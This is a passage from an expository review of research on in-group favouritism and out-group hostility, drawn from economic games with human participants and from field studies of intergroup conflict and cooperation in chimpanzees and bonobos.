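Efferson and colleagues then had people play the game in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have little reach. The players came from two horticultural groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart. Each group knew of the other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them.

Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal work. The first player sent between zero and five kina, which the experimenter doubled. Before learning the amount, the second player said how much they would send back for each of the six possible amounts, and the experimenter doubled that as well. Each pair played once and anonymously, and each player knew only which group the other came from.

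First players sent more to insiders than to outsiders, with odds of sending more than any given amount about six times as high. Second players were also more generous to insiders, with odds nearly five times as high. They sent back more to anyone who had sent them more, but they escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders. Only the combined model reliably predicts this pattern.

The second players' choices are better evidence of what people value. A first player may send little to an outsider because he expects little back, even if he cares about the outsider as much as anyone. The second player moves last, so he loses whatever he sends back. Second players therefore can't be treating insiders and outsiders differently because they expect different repayment, though they might be following a norm about whom people ought to repay.

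The experiment is weaker as evidence about evolution, because it involved 143 people from two groups, and they could have learned within their own lifetimes to treat insiders and outsiders differently. It does show favouritism between groups with no remembered history of fighting, and even outsiders got something back when they had been generous.

### When outsiders can return a favour

If outsiders get little because dealings with them matter little, more frequent dealings might change the result. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) varied how frequent those dealings were in *The evolution of universal cooperation*. Their basic model has two groups of four agents. Each agent can pay 1 to produce a benefit of 2 for its own group, pay 1 to produce a benefit of 3 that all eight agents share equally, or keep the money. The shared fund creates more in total, but half of it goes to the other group.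 If everyone in one group pays into the shared fund and everyone in the other pays only into their own group's fund, each member of the first group ends up with 1.5 and each member of the second with 3.5.

After contributing, agents meet in pairs, and one can give up 1 unit to give the other a larger reward. Universal cooperators, who contribute to the shared fund, reward other universal cooperators from either group. Parochial cooperators reward only other parochial cooperators in their own group. Free-riders contribute nothing and reward no one. Gross and colleagues then changed how often agents meet outsiders.

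Suppose each group has two universal and two parochial cooperators, and a reward is worth 7. If agents meet only insiders, both types gain an average of 2 from these exchanges. If half the meetings are with outsiders, a universal cooperator gains 2.5 and a parochial one gains 1, because the universal cooperator can earn rewards in meetings with both insiders and outsiders. In the simulations, parochial cooperation took over when agents met only insiders, while universal cooperation could take over when they met outsiders as often as insiders.

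When a reward was worth only 2.5, parochial cooperation could survive behind closed boundaries, but opening them left mostly free-riders. Splitting a population into many small groups favoured parochialism, while larger groups favoured universal cooperation. The result also depends on agents being able to identify and stop rewarding those who contribute but never reward anyone. Otherwise such agents gain at everyone else's expense, and cooperation can collapse.

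Gross and colleagues tested the model with 336 people in randomly formed groups of four, who played for 20 rounds with rewards worth 3. When people met only insiders in the reward stage, the estimated probability of paying into the shared fund was 52 percent. It rose to 73 percent when boundaries were open and people were equally likely to meet outsiders, while the probability of paying into their own group's fund fell from 37 to 20 percent. Players could see what the person they met had just done, but not who that person was. With open boundaries, they rewarded universal cooperators more often than parochial ones.

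The 52 percent is more than the simulations predicted for closed boundaries. Gross and colleagues found that people with more prosocial preferences were more likely to pay into the shared fund in both conditions, so rewards were not the only motive. Groups formed at random for an hour also lack the loyalties and grudges of real ones, which probably made cooperation between them easier.

However, the simulated universal cooperators cooperate with outsiders because outsiders can reward them, and do, so their behaviour does not yet show a positive γ.

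### Neighbours allied against newcomers

Cooperation can also cross group lines without becoming universal. In *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2023) modelled places that each hold three groups, two of which can join forces to eliminate the third. Some groups are residents, born locally, and others are newcomers. If most offspring stay near home but some move between neighbouring groups, the resident groups become related to each other. Selection can then favour residents that leave each other alone and attack newcomers. It can even favour a resident group that dies in a failed attack while its neighbour survives.

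This makes more individuals insiders, but the alliance still depends on having outsiders. When the benefit of an attack is room for more offspring to settle, alliances are most likely if few individuals travel far. But as fewer do, newcomers become rare, which weakens the reason for an alliance. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore doubt that this kind of cooperation is stable on its own. They suggest that it could be a starting point for other kinds, such as exchanging food that is plentiful in one place and scarce in another.

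### What outsiders are in each model

The models differ in many details, but the part outsiders play accounts for much of the difference in scope.

| Model | What outsiders are to the agent | Scope that evolves |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Bowles | enemies in war, trading partners in peace | insiders only, with hostility, or little altruism at all |
| Hammond and Axelrod | neighbours who compete for space | insiders only |
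| García and van den Bergh | members of competing groups | insiders only |
| *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* | strangers who may or may not help | insiders only, if like meets like often enough |
| Efferson and colleagues, both mechanisms | strangers met once, from a competing group | generous to insiders, much less so to outsiders |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | related neighbours, or unrelated newcomers | neighbouring groups, but not newcomers |
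| Gross and colleagues, closed boundaries | people who share a fund but never give rewards | insiders only |
| Gross and colleagues, open boundaries | partners who can give rewards | everyone in the population, if rewards are large enough |

Limited scope therefore does not depend on war, since it evolves whenever helping outsiders brings too little in return. In most of these models, agents can refuse to help an outsider but cannot harm one at a loss to themselves. The results of these models explain how γ could stay near zero, but they cannot show whether it would fall below zero, into hostility, without war.

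## Experiments that separate helping insiders from harming outsiders

Experiments can show whether people care little about outsiders' welfare or want to reduce it, but only if participants can help insiders without hurting anyone. Several of the best-known designs don't offer that choice.

### Designs that mix the two motives

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues asked people to divide points between anonymous members of their own group and another group. The groups were "minimal", with no shared history and nothing to fight over. Experimenters who use this method often sort people by whether they prefer paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Tajfel's participants still favoured their own group, as *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* recounts.

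Someone who gives 60 points to an insider and 40 to an outsider may care a little more about the insider, or may want the outsider to have less. Tajfel's social identity theory gives some reason to suspect the second motive, since it holds that people want their group to do better than other groups and therefore care about the gap between them.

Punishment can be ambiguous too. In Papua New Guinea, researchers ran a three-player game with the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who also took part in Efferson and colleagues' experiment. The first player had 10 kina and could give any part of it to the second, who had nothing. The third player had 5 kina and could spend one or two to punish the first player, who lost three kina for each one spent. Third players punished stinginess much more when the victim was from their own group, whichever group the stingy player came from. First players expected leniency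 from third players of their own group, and were stingy more often when the third player was from their group.

Hostility to outsiders can't explain why people punished fellow insiders on an insider's behalf. But hostility and indifference could each be part of the reason they did less for outsiders.

In some conflict games, a player may make the same payment to help insiders or to harm outsiders. In one of these, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, two groups of three people play against each other, and each player can keep some money or pay it into a pool that benefits the player's own group and harms the other. Keeping the money is also ambiguous, because the player may be selfish or may not want to hurt anyone.

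### Adding a harmless option

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a second pool, which benefits the player's own group just as much but leaves the other group alone. With the stakes that De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015), in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, used, each euro has these effects:

| What the player does with the euro | Player | Each of two other insiders | Each of three outsiders |
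|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays into the harmless pool | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Pays into the harmful pool | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

Adding a harmless pool helps separate players who want to help insiders from those who want to harm outsiders. Compared with keeping the euro, contributing to the harmless pool is worth α − 0.5 to a player, and contributing to the harmful pool is worth α − 0.5 − 1.5γ. If only the harmful pool exists, a player with α = 0.6 and γ = 0 will contribute, and so will a player with α = 0 and γ = −0.4, who doesn't care about insiders. When both pools are available, of these two, only the second prefers the harmful one. A third player, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, contributes to the harmless pool but would keep the euro if only the harmful pool existed.

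Halevy and colleagues ran an experiment with groups that existed only in the laboratory. Contributions to a pool that helped people's own group by hurting the other group were about 30 percent when it was the only pool, and about 6 percent when people could also contribute to a pool that helped their group without hurting the other. Total contributions were higher when the harmless pool was available (Weisel and Böhm, 2015, *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*). People also preferred the harmless pool after several rounds in which they could only help their group by hurting the other.

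### Rivals with a history

People who have just met have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Two of the clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, have one of the fiercest rivalries in the country. Each fan decided what to do with 40 euros, although only six fans, drawn at random, received the money. When both pools were available, 56 percent chose the harmless one and 23 percent the harmful one. Fans chose the harmful pool far more often than the laboratory groups had, but they were no more likely to choose it against their club's rivals than against other fans of their own club.

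Weisel and Böhm also tried a version in which one pool helped only insiders and the other helped outsiders too, at no extra cost. In this version, 35 percent chose to help only insiders, and 60 percent did when the outsiders were fans of a rival club. In a second experiment, 1,550 students played as supporters of mainstream German parties. Some faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, whom they regarded as morally opposed to them. Among these students, about half of those who contributed chose the harmful pool when there was one, and 85 percent of contributors withheld help from outsiders when it was free.

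If a single γ governed both decisions, these shares should be about equal. Someone with a negative γ should harm outsiders and refuse them free help, and someone with a positive γ should do neither. People were randomly assigned to one version, yet more of them withheld help than did harm. The overall difference was clear among the students, but among the football fans it could have been due to chance. One explanation Weisel and Böhm consider is that people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. The weight people put on outsiders seems to depend on whether they have to act against them. It may also depend on what other options people have. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel, 2015) found that people were less inclined to harm outsiders after having an opportunity to help them.

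### When people choose to harm

In Halevy's game each group can hurt the other, so fear of retaliation might restrain people. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, removed this risk by letting 48 people harm a group that could not retaliate. Players had 30 units of money in each of six rounds. On average, they put about nine units into a project that helped their own group and harmed nobody, five into one that helped their group just as much but at the victims' expense, and one into a project that hurt the victims and benefited nobody. The two harmful projects received 30 to 40 percent of everything the players contributed.

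People who choose a harmful project over an equally profitable harmless one could simply be indifferent to the harm, so Cacault and colleagues asked them for their reasons. Of the 33 who had used the project that hurt outsiders and helped insiders, 17 said they wanted to harm the other group, and only three said they saw no difference between the two projects. So hostility exists even between groups that experimenters have just created, though it was much weaker when harming outsiders didn't help insiders.

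Tiredness may also make people more willing to harm outsiders. De Dreu and colleagues had some of their 95 participants name the ink colours of words that spelled out different colours, a task that taxes self-control. These participants then put more money into the harmful pool than those who had done an easy version. Overall, participants put an average of 4.30 euros into the harmless pool and 2.11 into the harmful one. Böhm pointed out that even the tired participants put more into the harmless pool, so they had become less friendly to outsiders but not hostile on balance.

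De Dreu and others have also claimed that the hormone oxytocin promotes parochial altruism. Researchers have had trouble replicating oxytocin's effects on social behaviour, so this claim adds little to the evidence from the games.

People may attack because they are afraid. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, paired Japanese students and gave each one 1,000 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other 500 and kept the other from striking back. In an earlier study with higher stakes, almost half of the participants pressed the button when both players had one, but only one in 26 did when the other player had none. This suggests that they attacked more from fear than from spite. When Mifune and colleagues grouped 176 students by whether they preferred Klee or Kandinsky, 19.3 percent attacked insiders and the same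 share attacked outsiders.

Mifune and colleagues see this as evidence against Choi and Bowles's model, which they think predicts hostility even between minimal groups. But a disposition that evolved through wars over territory need not respond to groups based on a preference for Klee's paintings, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. *The Ontogeny of the Motivation That Underlies In-Group Bias* offers other evidence that the two motives are separate: preschool children already favoured insiders, but hostility to outsiders developed only after children turned six.

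People sometimes spend more to attack insiders than outsiders. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) ran a contest in 51 countries in which an attacker could spend money to take what a defender had left, and the defender could spend money to prevent it. Both spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers. In a British sample, people trusted compatriots more with their money but spent more on attacking them. Attackers can profit in this contest, so their spending doesn't measure ill will. But the results show that people who cooperate more with insiders don't necessarily compete less with them.

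### The size of favouritism

Favouritism is modest on average. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled 212 experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* and found an overall d of 0.32, where d is the difference between the average treatment of insiders and of outsiders, divided by the standard deviation. This means roughly that a randomly chosen person facing an insider will be more generous than a randomly chosen person facing an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism.

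*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18,411 people who all took the same test. Each person made 12 decisions about how much of 10 units to give to a partner, who received double the amount and could give in the same way. A third of the partners were compatriots, a third foreigners, and a third strangers of unstated nationality. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect size was d = 0.22. Most of the decisions involved imaginary money, but some randomly chosen people in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and showed the same favouritism.

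Generosity varied considerably between countries, but favouritism hardly did, and Romano and colleagues found no link between favouritism and the rule of law, religion or the prevalence of disease. Favouritism varied much more between individuals. Romano, Gross and De Dreu later analysed the same data by individual and found that 48 percent had given more to compatriots and 32 percent more to foreigners and strangers. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because each person made only four decisions about compatriots.

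The strangers provide a baseline, because people who wanted to penalise foreigners would give them less than they give strangers. Romano and colleagues instead traced the favouritism to extra generosity toward compatriots, and Balliet and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the experiments they pooled. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reports that people may still enjoy outsiders' misfortunes, but that concern for insiders is probably the stronger motive. Some groups produce no overall favouritism. In a mentoring programme described in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, 68 percent of participants treated people from their own centre and from another alike, and the rest divided evenly between favouring one and favouring the other.

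### Expecting help from insiders

Favouritism is weaker when the two people do not depend on each other. Balliet and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 0.19 in dictator games, where one person divides money and the other has no say, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on what the other does.

This fits the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's explanation, in which people assume that group members help each other and that anyone who doesn't gets a bad reputation and may lose their place in the group. They are generous to insiders because they expect generosity in return, though not necessarily from the same insiders. Someone with both weights at zero could behave this way.

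Experimenters can test whether people favour insiders to protect their own reputation by varying what the recipient knows. If both players know each other's group, generosity can improve the giver's reputation among insiders. If only the giver knows, the recipient can't tell that the gift came from an insider, so it doesn't improve the giver's standing in the group. People who simply care more about insiders should favour them in both cases, but people protecting their reputation should do so only in the first. Balliet and colleagues found stronger favouritism when both players knew, as Yamagishi's account predicts.

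The 42-nation study, which Yamagishi co-authored, gave less support to the part about reputation. Before half of their decisions, people learned that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. They then gave more to everyone, but favoured compatriots no more than they did in private. A pseudonym gives people little reputation to protect, so this was not a severe test. People did expect more cooperation from compatriots, and those with higher expectations tended to show more favouritism. This correlation doesn't establish that the expectations caused the favouritism, because people who like their compatriots may also think better of them.

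Expected returns probably don't fully explain favouritism. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) sorted 1,850 people into minimal groups and had them make many dictator-game choices. They found favouritism in every country, although its size varied far more than in the 42-nation study. But participants had first competed against an outsider for a bonus, which may have made the groups matter more to them.

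### Two preferences, measured separately

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also found that generous people discriminated more than selfish ones. But dictator games make selfish people look impartial, so this result may not mean that altruism and parochialism go together. Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem in five studies with 1,121 people.

The researchers measured individual altruism with six choices between money for the participant and money for someone else. They measured group preference with six choices about how to divide money between an insider and an outsider, which didn't affect the participant's payment. Someone who gives the insider as much as possible, regardless of what the outsider gets, counts as weakly parochial. Someone who lets the insider lose money so that the outsider ends up with less counts as strongly parochial.

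In the first study, Böhm and colleagues tested 156 German engineering or business students twice, two weeks apart, to check whether the measures were stable. On each measure, about four in five students fell into the same category both times. The more altruistic students also tended to be less parochial, with correlations of 0.54 in the first test and 0.43 in the second. The dictator games may therefore give the opposite impression largely because of how they treat selfish people.

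In the second study, 193 fans of Dortmund and Schalke played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which they could help their own side only by hurting the other. More altruistic fans contributed more, and so did more parochial fans. Each preference improved the prediction, but together with age and gender they explained only 12 percent of the variation in contributions.

The third study let 425 American supporters of the Democrats or the Republicans pay into the harmless pool as well as the harmful one. Altruistic people who were also parochial paid the most into the harmful pool, while altruistic people who cared about both sides paid more into the harmless one. The two preferences explained 21 percent of the variation in harmless contributions. They explained only 4 percent of the variation in harmful contributions, even with age and gender included, so other factors account for most of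 the variation in how much people harm outsiders in this game. Böhm and colleagues mention beliefs about what others will do as one possible factor.

The last two studies tested Choi and Bowles's prediction that conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial. One compared 61 Nyangatom men from Kibish, near the border, with 50 from the interior, several days' walk from any neighbouring people. In the previous six months, 54 percent of the border men had taken part in a battle or raid, compared with 16 percent of the interior men. The border men were more altruistic toward fellow Nyangatom (d = 0.40) but not measurably more parochial (d = 0.07).

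The men's group preferences could not differ much, because 100 of the 111 men were weakly parochial. They divided money between a Nyangatom and a member of a particular enemy group, and mostly ignored what the enemy got. Few gave up a fellow Nyangatom's money to make the enemy poorer. Across all five studies, at most 6 percent of the measurements could have come from strongly parochial people. Some of the same men go on raids in which people die. Such extreme violence between groups is compatible with neglect, because a man who gives no weight to what the enemy gets (γ = 0) may well join a raid if it brings home livestock.

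Men in the interior fought less but may have considered the conflict just as serious. For the fifth study, Böhm and colleagues therefore asked 236 Americans how much conflict they saw between the groups in each of five pairs, such as meat-eaters and vegetarians, Christians and Muslims, or supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Each person then completed both measures twice, once for the pair they rated highest and once for the lowest. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair (d = 0.14), but no more altruistic.

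So the same person can be parochial toward one group of outsiders and much less so toward another. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, a parochial individual is equally hostile to every other group. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the model cannot account for people who treat outside groups differently. The prediction about altruism doesn't hold everywhere either, since people in their samples from more peaceful societies were generally more altruistic than the Nyangatom.

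### Schools and lost letters in Belfast

*Cooperation and conflict*, by the anthropologists Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace, studied generosity outside a game, between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, who have a long history of violence. Silva and Mace paid people in Belfast five pounds for answering a questionnaire, then offered them a collection box for a local Catholic school, a local Protestant school or the charity Save the Children. People didn't know that the collection was part of an experiment. About 76 percent gave to their own community's school and 52 percent to the other community's.

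People who had experienced the most sectarian threat had a 20 percent chance of giving to the other community's school, compared with 64 percent for those who had experienced the least. They did not give more to their own side's school. The researchers also dropped stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented charities called CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID. People in the least threatened neighbourhoods posted about 70 percent of the letters addressed to the other community's charity, compared with 30 percent in the most threatened. Threat did not increase the share of letters people posted to their own side's charity.

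In Belfast, Save the Children served as the neutral baseline and received donations about as often as the insiders' school, while outsiders got less. In the 42-nation study, compatriots got more than strangers, and foreigners did no worse than strangers. A popular children's charity is a demanding baseline, but the pattern suggests that where groups have a violent past, favouritism can take the form of withholding ordinary kindness from outsiders.

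In December 2012, riots broke out over a decision to fly the British flag less often at Belfast City Hall. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, had collected donations in two of the affected neighbourhoods in May 2012, and they did so again in January 2013 and in May and June 2013. During the riots, average donations fell by about £1. Gifts to people's own schools fell by £1.23 and later recovered, though the estimate of the fall is uncertain. If conflict made people more generous to their own group, these gifts should have risen during the riots.

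The samples were small, with only 49 donations from before the riots, split among three kinds of recipient. Silva and Mace had no riot-free neighbourhood for comparison, and people may have had less to spare in January than in May. Other studies have found the opposite. In Burundi, people who had suffered most in the civil conflict gave more to anonymous members of their community. Silva and Mace object that such studies often don't establish whether the recipients count as insiders, so the studies may have measured a general increase in generosity.

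### What chance assigned and what it did not

Most of these experiments randomly assigned people to face an insider or an outsider, so we can be confident that group membership itself causes favouritism. This favouritism appears almost everywhere, even in groups formed minutes earlier. Whether people could help insiders without harming outsiders was also assigned at random, so the effect of having that option is well established too. Harm is much less common than favouritism, and it depends on the available alternatives, on who the outsiders are and perhaps on whether they can retaliate.

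Researchers cannot assign people to live through a war, so the evidence that conflict changes people's preferences is weaker. Böhm and colleagues found that Nyangatom men with stronger altruism were more likely to have fought, especially if they were also parochial. Fighting may have strengthened these preferences, or men who already had them may be more willing to volunteer. Families near the border may differ from others in ways unrelated to raids. Americans may see more conflict between groups because they already dislike one of them, and people in Belfast who distrust the other community may feel threatened by it more easily.

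Measuring the same people before and after an outbreak of violence that they neither caused nor expected would rule out some of these explanations. A change within one lifetime would show how people respond to conflict today, but not whether that response evolved through war, as Choi and Bowles proposed, or was learned.

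## Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos, two of our closest relatives, provide a natural comparison for studying the effects of war over thousands of generations, which nobody can test by experiment. The two species diverged one to two million years ago. Both live in communities with several adult males and females, and most females move to another community when they mature. In both species, members of a community groom each other, share food and form alliances, but the two species treat neighbouring communities very differently.

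### Patrols and killings among chimpanzees

Male chimpanzees regularly patrol the edges of their territory, travelling silently and close together. Arizona State University's *ASU-led study shows how working together on patrols benefits chimps* (2017) describes 20 years of patrols at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. About 30 percent of the patrols met neighbours, and 10 percent ended in violent fights. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, groups that encounter each other mostly just call from a distance. In *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties*, Samuni, Crockford and Wittig (2021) counted 491 encounters involving three Taï groups. About 1 percent were lethal, and none of the victims were fully grown.

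In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) combined five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They listed 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which 58 were observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred killings, the victim came from another community, although chimpanzees see their own community daily and rarely meet outsiders. They listed one suspected killing by bonobos.

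Their estimates imply about 33 killings per century of observation in an eastern chimpanzee community such as Ngogo, two in a western community such as those at Taï, and one in a bonobo community. Only the eastern rate clearly differs from the bonobo rate. In terms of killing, the familiar contrast between violent chimpanzees and peaceful bonobos is therefore mostly a contrast between eastern chimpanzees and bonobos.

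Some anthropologists blame the killings on people, who have fed chimpanzees and cut down their forests. Wilson and colleagues found that killings increased with population density and the number of adult males, but not with human disturbance. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, which is relatively undisturbed, and there were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site people have altered most. The effect of density was less certain when the analysis included suspected killings or bonobos. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports a lethal attack at low density, in the dry, open Issa Valley in Tanzania.

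Chimpanzees mostly attack when they have little to fear. In killings between communities, attackers typically outnumbered defenders by eight to one. When researchers played the call of a strange male, chimpanzees approached only if their party had at least three adult males. The fighters in Choi and Bowles's simulation, by contrast, risk death in every war, even when they win. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022), Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues found no evidence of self-sacrifice in conflicts between groups of animals, so they wrote of parochial "cooperation" instead of "altruism".

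### Cooperation against rivals

Patrolling still takes time and energy that a male could spend on feeding or mating, and the whole community benefits from a safe territory, including males that stay behind. This creates a social dilemma, but most males take part. In the 343 Taï encounters where the group responded actively and observers identified everyone present, 86 percent of males and 48 percent of females participated.

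Samuni and colleagues found that both sexes were more likely to join when more of the others did, and when an adult maternal relative or a regular grooming partner was there. Part of what looks like loyalty to the group may therefore be loyalty to particular relatives and friends.

The sound of outsiders alone can bring captive chimpanzees together. In *Uniting against a common enemy*, Brooks, Onishi and colleagues (2021) played calls of unfamiliar males to 29 chimpanzees in five groups, and crow calls for comparison. After hearing the strangers, the chimpanzees rested less and scratched and groomed themselves more, which are signs of vigilance and stress. They also stayed closer together and were less aggressive over food. Lemoine and colleagues report that wild chimpanzees at Taï likewise travel in larger parties when conflict with neighbours is intense.

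### The gains from taking territory

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 22 percent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

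| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Infants' risk of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The last row projects each period's rates over a whole lifetime. Trees in the territory did not fruit more often after the expansion, so a run of good fruiting years probably doesn't explain the change. Mothers may have eaten better because they had more space, and weakened neighbours may have killed fewer infants. But this was one expansion by one community, and another change at about the same time could have contributed.

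Hostile neighbours can also reduce reproduction where killings are rare. At Taï, females went longer between births when pressure from neighbours was high, and infants were less likely to survive if that pressure had been high during pregnancy.

These results suggest that a group that defeats its neighbours can have more offspring, as between-group selection in Price's equation requires. The males of the community fathered all its young, so they shared in the gains. But Wood and colleagues did not compare fighters with non-fighters, so the results don't show whether the males that took the greatest risks had fewer offspring than those that stayed behind.

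### Companions who became enemies

Members of the Ngogo community later turned on each other. It was the largest known group of wild chimpanzees, and for two decades its members moved freely between loose clusters. In 2015 the Western and Central clusters began to avoid each other. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) notes that the male hierarchy changed around that time, and that several males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before. By 2018 the clusters had become two groups with separate territories, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central.

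*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years, the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, told Live Science that there were more attacks in 2025 and 2026 (*Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*). He has cautioned against calling the conflict a civil war.

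Genetic evidence suggests that such splits happen about once every 500 years. The only earlier report, from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, is disputed partly because researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees there. The Ngogo split shows that chimpanzees can stop treating familiar companions as insiders. Some of them had groomed and patrolled together for years, and the change in how they treated each other was far too fast to be genetic. Current relationships seem to determine who counts as an insider, and chimpanzees have not evolved to protect a fixed set of individuals.

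### Bonobos that help their neighbours

*Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) describes two neighbouring communities in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers observed 31 adults over two years, according to Popular Science's *Wild bonobos show surprising signs of cooperation between groups*. The communities met nearly 100 times and spent a fifth of the observation period together. Some meetings lasted an hour and others several weeks.

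Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10 percent of more than 3,700 grooming interactions, 15 percent of alliances to attack a third bonobo, and 6 percent of food sharing were between members of different communities. Only 14 percent of the bonobos that shared food with a member of the other community got food back from that partner during the study.

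This low rate of repayment does not show that bonobos value outsiders' welfare. A recipient could return the favour by grooming the giver, supporting it in a fight, or sharing food after the study ended. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own community also cooperated more with the other one, and preferred cooperative partners there. Martin Surbeck, quoted in Moya (2023), says these partners "are more likely to return the favour". However, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds little support for the idea that bonobos share food in order to be repaid. It also describes a male at another site who gave antelope meat to females from his own group and a neighbouring one, so sharing food between groups isn't confined to Kokolopori.

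### Bonobo aggression

The same two communities also fight. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, recorded attacks by two or more bonobos on a single victim. Members of the same community made 206 such attacks in about 29,700 hours when no outsiders were around (0.7 per 100 hours), and 141 in about 5,600 hours when outsiders were present (2.5 per 100 hours). Of those 141 attacks, 108 were on outsiders. Joint attacks were therefore more than three times as frequent when the communities met.

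But these attacks do not amount to a collective defence of territory. Cheng and colleagues compare them with chimpanzees' patrols and encounters:

| | Chimpanzees at Taï and Ngogo | Bonobos at Kokolopori, outsiders present |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by males | about 85% | 4% |
| Participation by females | about 50% at Taï | 18.5% |
| Average number acting together | 8 at Taï, 13 at Ngogo | 2.4 |

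The comparison is rough, because the bonobo figures cover only joint attacks, while the chimpanzee figures include patrols. Still, a male bonobo was much less likely to join an attack when outsiders were present. In another 63 attacks, bonobos from both communities acted together, usually against a male. Urine samples showed no rise in oxytocin when outsiders were near, although earlier research had linked the hormone to group defence in chimpanzees.

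In August 2024, an encounter between the two communities led to an infant's death. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community chased and attacked Rose, a female from the other. Fifteen minutes later, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old infant. Her adolescent brother then took the infant, dropped it and dragged it along the ground. Their mother, Chapman, carried it until it died the next day, and kept carrying the body for two more days.

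This infant death is the first documented after an attack between bonobo communities. Foliage hid part of the fight, but the observers did not see any bonobo target the infant, and Gareta García and colleagues think the death may have been unintended. Chapman, a female bonobo, seems to have tried to nurse the infant, who was an outsider and not a maternal relative. At Wamba, another site in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two females adopted infants from other communities. Such care may resemble that of a bird feeding a cuckoo chick.

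Bonobos may share some of chimpanzees' reaction to strangers. Brooks, van Heijst and colleagues (2024), in *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos’ response to outgroup cues*, repeated the earlier playback experiment with 43 captive bonobos. The bonobos sat upright and groomed each other more after hearing unfamiliar males, but they did not move closer together, and the effects were weaker than in chimpanzees. The observers knew which calls were playing, which could have influenced what they recorded. If the result is right, groups may have become more cohesive in response to outsiders before the two species diverged.

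### Why the two species differ

One explanation is that where food is plentiful and reliable, apes can travel in larger parties, so attackers rarely find a lone victim whom they can kill safely. Western chimpanzees fit this explanation, because they tend to stay together more than eastern ones and kill less. Bonobo communities also meet more often when there is more fruit. But Ngogo's forest is rich in food, and its chimpanzees have the highest known rate of killing. Plentiful food can also support a dense population with many males, which Wilson and colleagues found to be associated with more killing. Lemoine and colleagues say that testing the explanation would require comparing food supplies systematically across sites. They add that leopards, a greater danger to western chimpanzees than to eastern ones, could also keep parties large.

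Alliances between females may restrain males. Males made up 92 percent of participants in chimpanzee killings. Female bonobos can rank high in their communities, and *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that female coalitions directed 85 percent of their attacks at males. Such attacks sometimes cause severe injuries. Females also cooperate across communities. At Kokolopori, 51 of the 63 alliances between members of different communities included only females. This makes it plausible that females prevent males from organising against neighbours. But the attack on Rose shows that female alliances can also attack outsiders. Peaceful meetings between communities may also come first and allow their females to become allies.

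What a community gains or loses by meeting its neighbours may also matter. Chimpanzees can gain territory by killing neighbours, while bonobos can groom, mate and share food with theirs. The two Kokolopori communities share more than half of their ranges. Meetings also increase competition for food and cause some bonobos injuries and stress. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure how meetings affect bonobo births and infant survival, as Wood and colleagues did for territorial expansion at Ngogo.

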